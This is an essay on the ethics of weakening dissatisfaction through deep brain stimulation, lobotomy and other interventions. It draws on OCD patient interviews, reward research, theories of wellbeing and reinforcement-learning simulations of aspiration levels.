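# Suppressing dissatisfaction by direct intervention on the human mind: safety and ethics

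## What it means to suppress dissatisfaction

Dissatisfaction is the feeling that one's situation falls short, and it tends to make a person look for something better. Suppressing dissatisfaction means lowering a person's capacity to feel it by intervening on the mind, without changing the situation the feeling is about. Brain surgery, psychiatric drugs and electrical stimulation of the brain can all weaken dissatisfaction, usually as a by-product of treating an illness. Clinicians as well as philosophers face the question of whether this ever benefits a person and how anyone could tell.

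Damiaan Denys, a psychiatrist in Amsterdam, treated a young woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have intrusive, frightening thoughts, feel driven to perform rituals such as washing and checking that they know are excessive, or both. Denys's team used deep brain stimulation (DBS), in which surgeons place electrodes in the brain and clinicians then adjust the current from outside. Her compulsions did not ease straight after the operation, but on one combination of settings she suddenly felt very happy. She asked Denys to leave the device as it was because she finally felt well. He told her that his job was to rid her of her complaints, not to make her happy, and he switched it off. When he described the case to the Dutch newspaper *NRC Handelsblad* in 2007, he said that doctors who started trading in happiness would be on a dangerous road.

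The ethics literature contains only a few sentences about the case, all from that interview, with no symptom scores or follow-up. This is too little to establish exactly what had happened to her.

### Three ways to feel better

A patient may feel better after such an operation for any of three reasons. The problem may have gone away. Her baseline, the mood she returns to when nothing in particular happens, may have risen, while good and bad events still affect her as much as before. Or she may have stopped minding a problem that is still there. Only the third change suppresses dissatisfaction in the full sense.

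Something like each of these also occurred in other patients at the same hospital. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (de Haan, Rietveld and colleagues, 2015), which Denys co-wrote, is based on interviews with 18 people at least six months after their operations. One participant had avoided many ordinary activities because, by their own count, each would have meant washing their hands 1,500 times afterwards. By the time of the interview, it was about 40 times, which took two minutes. Their problem was largely solved, which is enough to explain why their dissatisfaction with it would fade.

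Other participants felt better and less anxious but were disappointed that they still spent hours on their rituals. One put the reduction in complaints at 20 per cent and was glad of it, but wanted a larger one. This participant said it was "not good" to still have to wash their hair every day, preferably two or three times. These participants' mood had improved, but they could clearly still be dissatisfied with their situation.

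On certain settings, one participant went on washing with boiling water but sang while doing it. This is close to a pure case of not minding. The same participant told the interviewer that it was crazy, so they could recognise that something was wrong at least afterwards, though presumably this judgement had little influence on them while they were washing. A person can lose the feeling that something is wrong and still know that it is, or regain that knowledge later.

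Real patients are harder to sort this way than the three descriptions suggest, because many of the alarms in OCD are false. A participant who used to flee any place that served coffee could now wipe a spill off their clothes and think no more of it. The coffee was never a danger, so the participant lost nothing useful, and not minding it is the cure. Full suppression requires the person to stop minding a real problem. Boiling water is a real problem, and so are compulsions that take up most of a day, which is why the situation of Denys's patient looks more worrying than the coffee.

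It is also hard to establish that a problem has persisted. Clinicians usually score OCD on the Yale-Brown scale, and at Denys's hospital a patient counts as a responder if the score falls by at least 35 per cent. De Haan and colleagues point out that a patient who goes from 16 hours of compulsions a day to 9 gets the same score, and that the scale does not measure how much a patient avoids or how tense she is during a ritual. One official non-responder, who still spent roughly as long on compulsions as before, said that DBS had saved their life by making it bearable. If those hours could not be reduced, feeling less terror during them seems a plain relief. De Haan and colleagues leave the matter open. They call feeling better "a huge gain" but also find it undesirable for a situation to stay as bad as it was while the patient only stops experiencing it that way.

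Timing further complicates the case of Denys's patient, because the effects of DBS arrive in stages. Van Westen, Rietveld and Denys report in *Effective Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Requires Clinical Expertise* (2019) that mood often improves almost at once, obsessions over weeks and compulsions over months. *Mechanisms of DBS*, a later review, gives seconds for mood, minutes for anxiety, days for obsessions, and weeks or months for compulsions. De Koning, Figee and colleagues report in *Rapid effects of deep brain stimulation reactivation on symptoms and neuroendocrine parameters* (2016) that a short lift in mood often precedes the clinical response. Sometimes the lift amounts to hypomania, a period of abnormally raised mood and energy, milder than mania, in which people often judge their own state poorly. Some researchers have suggested that these early lifts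 predict who will do well in the long run.

So a happy patient with unchanged compulsions might have stopped minding her illness, or she might be in the first week of recovering from it. We cannot tell which from a single report of feeling well. We would need to follow her over time and observe how she reacts when her day goes badly.

### Pain, sadness and depression

Dissatisfaction often occurs alongside other unpleasant states, and a treatment that relieves one may not relieve the others. Pain is a bodily sensation and need not involve a judgment about one's life. A runner with aching legs may be entirely content with the run. Sadness is typically a response to loss. A widower can be deeply sad without thinking there is anything to seek, because he cannot get back what he lost. Dissatisfaction involves a comparison between how things are and how they might be, and it can be quite mild.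 A cheerful person with no pain or grief can still feel, most mornings, that she is in the wrong job.

Depression is different again, because it is an illness in which low mood or a loss of interest persists and affects nearly everything. A depressed person may well be dissatisfied, even with everything at once, but the feeling often no longer prompts her to seek something better. Good news does not lift her mood much, and no alternative looks worth the effort of trying. If that is right, successful treatment may leave her more capable of useful dissatisfaction, because she can again see something better and pursue it.

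The most direct observations of this kind come from OCD, so they support the claim about depression only by analogy. Van Westen and colleagues interviewed the eight clinicians who set the stimulators at the Amsterdam hospital and spent 130 hours watching them work. The clinicians kept adjusting the current until they sensed that a patient was "being moved", by which they meant a change in behaviour, emotion and willingness to take part in treatment. When one patient's device came on, she looked round, saw her husband in tears and immediately began to cry too. The team counted this as a sign that the treatment was working. After DBS, another woman thought she could do therapy exercises that she had repeatedly refused.

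Some of the people de Haan and colleagues interviewed found new things to be unhappy about. One finally had time for friends and discovered that she had none. Another looked through old holiday albums, saw his anxiety in photograph after photograph, and became very depressed when he realised what an awful life he had led. Their illness had taken up so much of their attention that they had little left to notice what else was missing. A person whose dissatisfaction had simply been reduced would be unlikely to have these reactions.

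Fourteen of the 18 took more interest in the world around them after DBS, but one woman became less curious and cared less about other people, which she regretted. The interviewers chose participants for variety, so the numbers are weak evidence of how common each change is. Van Westen and colleagues suggest that "being moved" may be a general effect of stimulation at their target in the brain, since related studies that included depressed patients found similar changes. They offer this only as a guess, but it is a reasonable one, and it is enough reason not to assume that whatever lifts a patient's mood must also dull her.

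### Wanting and liking

Denys's patient said that she felt happy and asked for the stimulation to continue. Seventy years of research on brain stimulation give reasons not to treat her request as confirmation that she felt happy.

In 1953, James Olds and Peter Milner at McGill University put a rat with an electrode in its brain into an open enclosure, and Olds gave it quarter-second bursts of current from a hand-held button. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last shock. He and Milner then let rats deliver the current to themselves by pressing a lever, and published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954). In a later experiment, rats that received no current stepped on a pedal about 25 times in the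 first hour, mostly by accident, and at most five times an hour after that. Rats that received current for stepping on it did so at least 200 times in their first hour. With electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a deep brain region involved in hunger and thirst, rates reached several thousand an hour. These rats crossed electrified grids to reach the lever, and some ignored food to the point of starvation.

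These findings undermined a theory then popular among psychologists, that animals act only to reduce some need or discomfort. The rats worked for the current even though they had no evident need for it, so motivation does not have to start from dissatisfaction. Olds later wrote that many people had come to regard the stimulated regions as the brain's counterparts of the good things in life, and the regions became popularly known as "pleasure centres".

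The number of times an animal presses a lever measures how hard it will work for brain stimulation, which is separate from whether it enjoys it. Even in early experiments, rats that worked to start the current would often work to stop it as well. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of having had enough and kept going for 48 hours until they were exhausted, unlike hungry animals given food. The few human cases point both ways. A man known as B-19, whom the American psychiatrist Robert Heath allowed to stimulate himself in 1972, reported pleasure and pleaded for a few more presses when the unit was taken away. Another patient, whose doctors described her case in 1986, spent entire days stimulating herself at home, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on her finger from adjusting the dial. Her behaviour is strong evidence of a compulsion but much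 weaker evidence that she enjoyed the stimulation.

The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge made the distinction systematic. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* they recall that they too once believed that pleasure was produced by dopamine, a chemical messenger in the circuits these electrodes tend to activate. Addiction was one problem for this view. Repeated drug use can sensitise the dopamine system, so that it reacts more strongly to the drug. If dopamine were pleasure, addicts should enjoy each dose more and be able to manage on less, but nobody thinks addiction works that way. The other problem came from Berridge's experiments, which measured enjoyment independently of effort, using the facial and mouth movements that rats make when they taste something.

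Later studies support the distinction between wanting and liking. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, reports that raising dopamine makes rats run faster towards sweet food, eat more of it and work harder for it, while blocking dopamine does the opposite. Neither reliably changes how much the rats like the taste, and the review finds the same for people.

Researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure a thing gives, from "wanting", in quotation marks, the pull it exerts. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* separates this pull from wanting in the everyday sense. "Wanting" tends to surge when a cue appears and makes the cue itself attractive, whereas everyday wanting depends on memory and on beliefs about what an action will bring. The two usually occur together. Dissatisfaction is more closely related to everyday wanting, since it requires some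 idea of what would be better.

Edmund Rolls doubts that the split between wanting a reward and enjoying it is fundamental. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, he calls it an "apparent dissociation". On his theory, genes or learning specify something as a reward, and that single specification explains both why an animal works for it and what the animal feels on getting it. Yet Rolls also grants that learned cues can trigger approach under dopamine's control, and that this contributes to addiction. That is enough reason to doubt that frantic pressing proves pleasure.

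People can badly want stimulation that they do not much enjoy. This is a real concern for DBS, because the patients in the interview study had their electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a main target of the brain's dopamine pathways. Denys's patient, unlike a rat, could say how she felt, and there is no particular reason to disbelieve her. But her wish to keep the settings adds little to what she said. Even if she enjoyed the stimulation a great deal, that would not settle whether her life was going better.

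### What it is for a life to go well

Philosophers use "wellbeing" or "welfare" to mean how well a life is going for the person living it, but they disagree about what it consists of. Four accounts of wellbeing are relevant to suppressing dissatisfaction.

Hedonists hold that how well a life goes depends only on how much pleasure and suffering it contains, whatever causes those feelings.

Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. What she wants is mostly outside her mind, so she can be wrong about whether she has it. Most of these theorists count only the desires she would have if she were properly informed, because people often want things that turn out to be bad for them.

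Defenders of objective goods hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge or achievement, are good for a person whether or not she desires or enjoys them.

L. W. Sumner, in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), identifies wellbeing with a person's satisfaction with her own life, provided that she is informed about its real conditions and judges it by her own values. To be satisfied, she must both judge that her life is going well on balance and experience it as fulfilling. Sumner thus gives considerable weight to what people say about their lives, but allows that they can be wrong about their wellbeing if they are misinformed or their values are not their own.

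The four accounts give similar answers for most people most of the time. They differ when someone feels fine even though their circumstances have not improved, and an electrode can produce that state in seconds.

### How one doubt leads to the next

Suppression raises a series of worries, each of which depends on the one before. If an intervention weakens the feeling that something is wrong, a person who relied on that feeling may fail to notice a problem, or may notice it and do nothing about it. She will sincerely say that she is well when asked, but her answer will be a poor guide to whether the problem has gone. Van Westen and colleagues note that patients are often unaware at first of quite pronounced changes in their own symptoms, so this difficulty can arise in practice. Her consent to further treatment is then also in doubt, because she would be basing it on a mood that the treatment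 produced.

Retrospective endorsement, a person's approval of a change in her mind after it has happened, is ordinarily good evidence that the change was worth making. All 18 people in the Amsterdam interviews preferred to have DBS, including those it had disappointed, and for many of them that preference is easy to understand. But some changes may be self-endorsing, meaning that they cause the person to approve of them whether or not she is better off.

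None of these steps is inevitable. The feeling may have been a false alarm, a relative may spot the problem, or a lifted mood may leave her judgement as sound as before. In Denys's clinic, the patient had asked the person who controlled the settings to leave them alone, but the sequence stopped because he did not share her mood.

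## What dissatisfaction does for the person who feels it

The case against suppressing dissatisfaction depends on the feeling being useful. Psychologists who study affect, the pleasant or unpleasant side of experience, often treat it as feedback. A person feels bad when things go badly, and the bad feeling changes what she pays attention to and what she does next. If that is right, an intervention that removes the feeling also removes the feedback. But the feedback can be wrong or far too sensitive, and then the person may be better off with less of it.

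### Moods as information

As a graduate student in the late 1970s, Norbert Schwarz noticed that his life looked better on some days than on others, although nothing important had changed. He and the psychologist Gerald Clore suspected that people judge their lives partly by how they happen to feel when asked. They published two experiments on this in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983) and looked back on them in *Mood as Information* (2003).

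In one experiment, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their lives in vivid detail, and then rated how satisfied they were with life. The experimenters told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Students who had recalled a sad event generally rated their lives lower, but those who could blame the room for their mood gave about the same ratings as students whose mood had not been altered. The sad memories alone could not explain the low ratings, because the students who could blame the room had recalled them too. A bad mood seemed to lower the ratings only when students took it to be about their lives.

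The other experiment was a telephone survey of 84 people. They reported higher satisfaction on sunny days than on rainy ones, unless the interviewer had begun by asking about the weather.

Students in a good mood did not discount their mood when they had a similar excuse to. Schwarz later suggested that people in a good mood are less inclined to analyse its source. If so, someone whose mood improves because of a treatment may be slow to question whether her life is as good as it feels.

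Nine attempts to replicate the original findings, with 118 to 401 participants each, mostly found no significant effect of mood on life satisfaction, and the effects that did appear were much smaller than the original ones. *Affect and satisfaction time dependency* (2024), which sampled people's feelings and satisfaction repeatedly, found that the two were closely related at any given moment, but a correlation cannot show that mood causes the judgment. A rainy day therefore probably does little to change what people think of their lives as a whole.

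In *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (2010), Schwarz argues that feelings carry information, and he separates feelings caused by the thing a person is judging from feelings with another cause. If Tom feels good because he has seen Susan, the feeling is information about how he responds to her. If he feels good because the sun is out, it may mislead him about her. Experimenters usually study misleading feelings because these are easier to separate from the facts, but Schwarz thinks people do well to attend to feelings caused by the thing they are judging. By the same reasoning, dissatisfaction caused by a bad job is evidence about the job, while a low mood caused by an illness is poor evidence about the job, even if it feels much the same.

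Bad moods also appear to change how people think. When Schwarz and his colleagues tested this in 1990, sad participants thought the arguments through and happy ones did not. The researchers had expected sad people to be too busy explaining their mood to follow an argument closely. Schwarz argues that a bad mood signals a problem, which makes people look at the details, while a good mood signals that their usual routines will do.

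The evidence closest to dissatisfaction itself comes from a small 1993 experiment described by Schwarz, in which Leonard Martin and colleagues asked happy and sad participants to list birds. Happy participants stopped sooner than sad ones when asked whether they were satisfied with what they had done, but continued longer when asked whether they were enjoying the task. A bad mood can thus increase or reduce effort, depending on what the person thinks it is about. A person whose mood has been artificially raised and who asks herself whether her situation is good enough is in the position of the happy participants who stopped early.

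Schwarz's theory also assumes that changes in feeling are more informative than stable states, although few experiments have tested this directly. If the assumption is right, a person who has felt equally dissatisfied with everything for years learns little from the feeling. Removing it would deprive that person of less information than it would someone who feels dissatisfied only when she thinks about her marriage.

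### A reward formula with dissatisfaction in it

These experiments suggest that people use their feelings as evidence, but not whether they do better as a result. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, approached this second question with simulations. They used reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program, known as an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Usually the agent learns directly from the score that its designer wants it to maximise. Dubey and colleagues kept the score, which they call objective reward, but let the agent learn from a different number, which they call subjective reward:

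f = w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q) + w₃·(r − ρ)

- f is the subjective reward for the latest action.
- r is the objective reward for that action, such as 1 for reaching food and 0 for reaching an empty square.
- Q is the agent's estimate, before it sees the result, of what the action is worth in that place, including later rewards.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the aspiration level, a standard that the designer gives the agent.
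- w₁, w₂ and w₃ are weights between 0 and 1 that set how much the reward itself, the comparison with expectations and the comparison with the aspiration level each count.

The last term comes closest to dissatisfaction, because it is negative whenever the reward falls short of the standard. After each action, the agent moves Q towards f plus the discounted value of the best action it could take next. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines what fraction of the way Q moves.

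We can show what the aspiration level does with an example of our own, which is much simpler than the simulations. An agent chooses between action A, which gives a reward of 0.3, and action B, which gives 0.7. It always takes the action with the higher estimated value. Both estimates start at 0, and the agent happens to try A first. The learning rate is 1, so each new result replaces the old estimate, and the agent ignores future reward. Let w₁ = w₃ = 1, w₂ = 0 and ρ = 0.8.

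The subjective reward for A is 0.3 + (0.3 − 0.8) = −0.2. This is below 0, the starting value of B, so the agent tries B. The subjective reward for B is 0.7 + (0.7 − 0.8) = 0.6, so the agent keeps choosing B. If w₃ is set to 0, the aspiration level no longer counts, and the subjective reward for A becomes 0.3. Because this is above 0, the agent never tries B. It forgoes 0.4 at every step, and nothing in its subjective reward indicates the loss.

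The usefulness of dissatisfaction here depends on the aspiration level, ρ. With the original weights, if ρ is between 0.6 and 1.4, the agent leaves A and gets a positive subjective reward from B. If ρ is below 0.6, it stays with A. If ρ is above 1.4, it still settles on B, because B is better than A, but its subjective reward stays negative permanently. Its dissatisfaction then no longer achieves anything, because there is no better option to find.

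In this example, the closest equivalent to suppressing dissatisfaction is lowering ρ from 0.8 to 0.5 before the agent has tried B. The subjective reward for A rises to 0.1 and the agent keeps choosing A, although its actual reward is still only 0.3. Adding the same amount to every value, including those of untried actions, would not change the agent's choices. This is roughly the goal of proposals to keep the signal without the suffering.

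The result depends on assuming that the agent's estimates of untried actions start at 0. If its estimate of B started at 1, an agent with no aspiration level would also leave A, because it would expect B to be better. So optimism can prompt a search without any dissatisfaction. Dubey and colleagues compared the two mechanisms in their own simulations and concluded that this kind of optimism does not fully account for the benefits of an aspiration level.

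### How much the agents gained

Most of the simulations took place on a grid of squares with walls. One square contained food worth 1, a few contained poison worth −1, and a few were sinkholes that were hard to leave. Dubey and colleagues searched through 1,330 combinations of weights and a range of aspiration levels, and compared the best agent of each type over 100 versions of each environment. The average total objective rewards on a 7 × 7 grid were:

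| Environment | Reward only | Expectations only | Aspiration only | Expectations and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after reaching the food | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Agents with an aspiration level alone collected 59 per cent more than reward-only agents in the easiest environment, about twice as much in the next, and more than three times as much when the food moved.

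The reason is much the same as in the two-action example. An agent that learns only from reward rates an empty square it has visited ten times no lower than one it has never seen, so it finds food largely by accident. An agent with an aspiration level gives each empty square it visits a negative value and moves on to new ones.

The aspiration level also helps when a reward disappears. In a simplified version with four squares, a reward-only agent's estimate of the food square's value climbs towards 100. When the food disappears, the estimate falls so slowly that the agent stays where it is. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the estimate climbs only towards 5, and once the food is gone, each visit to the empty square counts as a substantial loss, so the agent soon leaves.

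These gains are large, but the reward-only agents were weak competitors because they explored only through occasional random moves and had no bonus for trying something new. Dubey and colleagues also simulated agents that repeatedly chose between ten options with uncertain payoffs, and included a standard algorithm that tracks its uncertainty about each option and favours those it has tried least. When the payoffs were well spread out and stable, this algorithm earned 4,876 on average, more than any agent with an aspiration level, fixed or changing. An agent with a fixed aspiration level earned 4,649, and a reward-only agent earned 4,384. So dissatisfaction is one way to keep a learner searching, but in a stable world it may not be the best. When the payoffs suddenly changed halfway through, the agents with aspirations did better than the algorithm, which assumes that payoffs stay the same.

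### When dissatisfaction stops helping

An aspiration level that is too high lowers an agent's performance as well as its subjective reward. On a larger, 13 × 13 grid where food was harder to reach, agents with only an aspiration level collected 103 on average, while those that also adjusted to their expectations collected 130. In a simplified version of this grid, Dubey and colleagues found that an aspiration-only agent had learned to take three steps to food that was one step away. The simulation sent the agent back to the start each time it reached the food, and the agent had come to value the start so negatively that it began to avoid the food. Lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life largely solved the problem.

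Aspirations can also be too low. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 gets a positive subjective reward of 0.1 for standing on an empty square, so it will most likely never find the food. If subjective reward is happiness, this agent is happy even though it is doing badly. Across the simulations, the agents that collected the most objective reward tended to be moderately unhappy.

Comparisons did not help when the options were nearly equal. With ten options that all gave nearly the same reward, reward-only agents earned 4,792, those with fixed aspirations earned 4,786, and those with changing aspirations earned 4,791. The agents with aspirations had lower subjective reward throughout. This is probably the best evidence in the simulations for reducing dissatisfaction. A person who keeps agonising over equally good flats or jobs gains little from her dissatisfaction and would be better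 off without it.

When payoffs kept changing, the most successful agent had an aspiration level that rose at every step. It earned 34,609, against 32,220 for a reward-only agent, but its subjective reward fell continually. Whether such an agent is doing well depends on whether we count what it earns or how it would feel.

### Why a good alarm is often wrong

A feeling can be useful even if it is wrong most of the time. Randolph Nesse, who studies medicine from an evolutionary perspective, explains why in *The smoke detector principle* (2018). Smoke detectors often go off when there is no fire, but people keep them because a false alarm is a nuisance and a missed fire can kill. Nesse argues that natural selection has shaped anxiety, pain, coughing and other defences to produce many false alarms for a similar reason.

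Suppose that responding to a possible danger causes a loss of 1 and prevents the harm completely, while failing to respond to a real danger causes a loss of 100. If the chance of danger is p, the average loss from not responding is 100 × p, so responding is worthwhile when p is above 1 per cent. More generally, the threshold is the loss from responding divided by the loss from the harm.

When the chance of danger is 2 per cent, 98 out of 100 alarms are false, and it still makes sense to respond to all of them. Nesse uses an example with the same 1 per cent threshold and concludes that 99 per cent of responses will be false alarms. That figure is right only for alarms exactly at the threshold, since stronger signals are more often correct. But most of the alarms in a well-set system can easily be false.

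If the loss from the harm falls to 10, perhaps because medicine or the law has made it less serious, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. Responding to a 2 per cent chance of danger then means losing 1 to prevent an average loss of 0.2, so many alarms that used to be worthwhile no longer are.

To see what follows for suppression, imagine 100 signals, 90 of them faint, with a 2 per cent chance of danger, and 10 of them strong, with a 30 per cent chance. These numbers are our own. The expected total costs are:

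| Policy | If the harm costs 100 | If the harm costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to every signal | 100 | 100 |
| Respond only to strong signals | 190 | 28 |
| Never respond | 480 | 48 |

When the harm has a severity of 100, the most sensitive alarm is best, even though about 95 of its 100 alarms are false. If the severity drops to 10, having no alarm is better than keeping the old setting. This is a serious objection to defending a painful feeling only because it once helped our ancestors. But retuning the alarm is better than removing it, because the strong signals are still worth responding to.

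How easily anxiety should be triggered depends on how common a danger is as well as how harmful it is. *Adaptive function and correlates of anxiety during a pandemic* points out that a lower threshold is best where there are many threats, so people there should be more anxious. Someone who moves from a violent home to a safe one may keep the low threshold that suited the old one.

The suffering an alarm causes is a further reason to retune it. Natural selection sets thresholds by their effects on survival and reproduction, and Nesse measures the burden of an alarm in calories. The person who feels the alarm has reason to count her suffering too. Suppose the burden is 1 without her suffering and 5 with it. Against a harm of 100, the alarm should then go off only when the chance of that harm is above 5 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. An alarm that is well set for passing on genes may therefore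 go off too easily for the person's wellbeing.

This fits doctors' experience that they can often block fever, cough or anxiety safely. *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders* (2019) treats the safety of many painkillers as evidence that pain is often greater than it needs to be. But Nesse warns that blocking a defence sometimes ends in disaster, as when suppressing a patient's cough too much after surgery leads to pneumonia. Even if many patients have done well without a defence, the next one may need it.

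Dissatisfaction is less like a smoke detector than panic is. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* describes how Nesse and his colleagues developed the smoke detector comparison for panic attacks and suggested that it may apply to depression too. An all-or-nothing panic response is valuable because it is fast. An impala that stops to investigate a noise may be too late to escape if a lion made it. A person who is unhappy in her career usually has months to think about it, so she has less need for an alarm that goes off at the slightest sign of trouble. It still matters whether a missed problem would do her more harm than a false alarm, but the case for tolerating a very high rate of false alarms is weaker.

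### Alarms that prevent their own correction

Frazer Meacham and Carl Bergstrom, two biologists, point out that the smoke-detector principle does not explain why some people's alarms are badly set while most people's work well. In *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* (2016), they model a fox that comes across burrows, each containing either a rabbit, worth 1, or a badger, worth −1. In a good environment a quarter of the burrows contain badgers, and in a bad one three quarters do. The fox can find out which environment it is in only by digging.

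A fox that finds a badger, then a rabbit, then two more badgers should stop digging. Stopping is the best policy given what it knows. But if the fox is in a good environment, it has been unlucky and will never find out, because it has stopped digging. After 20 burrows, 11.1 per cent of foxes in good environments wrongly believed they were probably in a bad one. Only 0.2 per cent made the opposite mistake, because a fox that is too optimistic keeps digging and soon meets more badgers.

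A strong argument for treatment is that excessive alarm can stop a person from getting the evidence that would correct it, so weakening the alarm may let her learn more. The participant with OCD who fled places that served coffee had little chance to discover that coffee was harmless.

But the model also shows why it would be a mistake to treat every pessimist this way. If good and bad environments are equally common, Meacham and Bergstrom's figures imply that only about one in ten of the pessimistic foxes is wrong. The others are avoiding burrows that really are full of badgers. A fox cannot tell which group it belongs to without digging, and an observer would have to look at the burrows as well as the fox's caution.

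### From simulated agents to people

Simulations can show that a mechanism would work under stated conditions, but the modeller chooses those conditions. In Gao and Edelman's *Between Pleasure and Contentment* (2016), happiness leads simulated agents to explore, which is almost the opposite of its role in Dubey and colleagues' formula. The agents search for food farther away when their motivation, which depends on their wellbeing, is high compared with its past level.

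Gao and Edelman's agents could not learn during their lives. The half that gathered the most food, after a deduction for their actions, had offspring with the same settings, and the researchers observed which settings spread. When food was scarce, the most successful agents gave momentary pleasure a weight of 0.2 and longer-term contentment 0.8. When food was abundant, the best weight for momentary pleasure was 0.9. Agents whose contentment rose more with good changes than it fell with bad ones did better in all four environments. But when the researchers added poison, so that it made up 70 per cent of the items, agents that reacted more to bad changes did better in every environment.

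Gao and Edelman contradict themselves about whether agents benefit from comparing themselves with others when food is scarce. Their results show a benefit, but their abstract states that the comparison harms the agents. The simulations therefore support only the conclusion that the best balance between pleasure, contentment and dissatisfaction depends on the environment.

As far as anyone knows, none of these agents feels anything. Dubey and colleagues assume, for the sake of comparison, that an agent's subjective reward is its happiness at that moment, and they acknowledge that this blurs the distinction between wanting and liking. A negative reward that makes an agent move to another square might correspond to misery in a person, or to a mild restlessness that she hardly minds. The agents also cannot choose their own aspirations or compare themselves with one another, as people do. Only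 experiments on people can show whether weakening their dissatisfaction also weakens their learning.

Another difficulty is that the designer of a simulation decides what counts as success. We can say that an agent with low aspirations is happy but doing badly because we know where the food is and have decided that food is what matters. No one can look up the objective reward of a human life. A hedonist would say that the agent on the empty square, which collects 0.1 at every step, might be doing quite well if its subjective reward were real pleasure.

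## How surgery, stimulation and drugs weaken dissatisfaction

A programmer can weaken a simulated agent's dissatisfaction by changing one number, but doctors have no such number to change in a person. They can cut, heat, stimulate or medicate circuits that help produce emotion and motivation. These circuits also have other functions, so a patient who becomes less distressed may change in other ways too.

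Each method might change a person's baseline mood, her responsiveness (how far events move her mood from that baseline) or her concern (how much she minds a particular problem). Suppose a woman's mood is usually 5 out of 10, rises to 7 on a good day and falls to 3 on a bad one. If a treatment raises her baseline by 1, her good days become 8 and her bad days 4. If it halves her responsiveness instead, her good days become 6 and her bad days 4. A doctor who saw her only on bad days could not tell these effects apart. If the treatment only lowers her concern about her debts, her mood improves on the days when she would have worried about them and stays the same on the others.

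### Lobotomy

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began destroying some of the fibres that connect the rest of the brain to the frontal lobes, which people need for planning and judgement. He first injected alcohol and later cut the fibres with a hand-held instrument. According to *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*, Moniz reported substantial improvement in 14 of his first 20 patients, but the accuracy of his measurements is doubtful. In *Prefrontal Leucotomy in the Treatment of Mental Disorders* he described the procedure as "a simple operation, always safe" and mentioned no harmful effects. He won a Nobel Prize for it in 1949. The American doctors Walter Freeman and James Watts developed their own version, lobotomy, and many people now use that name for both.

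Some of the early patients also had severe pain, and doctors noticed that they reacted to it less after the operation. Surgeons then began to operate for pain alone. Howarth and Gardner describe 25 patients with terminal cancer in *Transorbital Leukotomy for the Pain of Malignant Disease*. The surgeons reached the frontal lobes through the bone above the eyes and cut fibres there, which took five to ten minutes. Eleven patients had a good result, five had a fair one, seven did not change and two died.

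A good result meant that the patient complained noticeably less and needed no sedation, or that drugs now controlled the pain more easily. A fair result meant that the patient still needed moderate sedation but had a better attitude. Neither definition required the pain itself to be weaker. The surgeons had no comparison group. They warned that the effect might not last, so they kept the operation for people who usually had only a few months to live.

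*When Pain Isn't Painful*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, recounts that some lobotomised people said they still felt their pain but were no longer "bothered" by it. Time's *Attack on Pain* also describes patients who tolerated pain better after a lobotomy, though it might have been as intense as before. These patients became less concerned about their pain. A patient dying of a tumour can do nothing about it, so she loses little by ceasing to mind the pain.

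But lobotomy often changed much more than concern. Patients could lose initiative, become indifferent, behave without restraint or find it hard to plan, according to *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network*. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon, quotes the view that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality". A patient might seem calmer because her distress had eased or because she had lost the initiative to complain.

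Surgeons performed leucotomies on more than 10,000 people in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954. Over 40 per cent reportedly recovered or greatly improved, but it is unclear how many would have improved anyway. A psychiatrist named Robin compared mental hospital patients who had had the operation with others who had not. According to The Spectator (1959), he found that the operation did not make patients more likely to leave hospital or less likely to return, and did not improve their behaviour on the ward. The reviewer thought the study well planned but pointed out that less disabled patients, such as people with severe obsessions who had managed to live at home, might have done better.

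Stengel observed in *The Patients' Attitudes to Leucotomy and its Effects* that patients did not spontaneously complain about the operation even when the result was unsatisfactory, which he found astonishing. Apathy is one explanation, but some patients and relatives had their own reasons to be pleased. An article in The Psychologist on Walter Freeman's correspondence argues that patients and families largely shared his view of the operation's purpose and also highly valued a return to a "productive" life.

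### Smaller lesions

Surgeons now destroy much smaller areas, which they locate with brain scans. In a cingulotomy, they make lesions in the white matter beneath the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each frontal lobe that contributes to emotion. Discover's *Is Lobotomy Back?* describes a Harvard series in which psychiatrists judged that a little over a third of patients had improved greatly and another quarter had possibly responded. These patients were severely ill and no other available therapy had helped them, so even a modest success rate could be worthwhile.

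Cingulotomy is less selective than its name suggests. *The cingulum bundle* reports that a typical operation also damages nearby cortex and interrupts fibres from many other places, including the thalamus and the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. It adds that early researchers often had no control group, made no formal assessments after surgery and knew which patients had undergone it. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether patients lost initiative or judgement.

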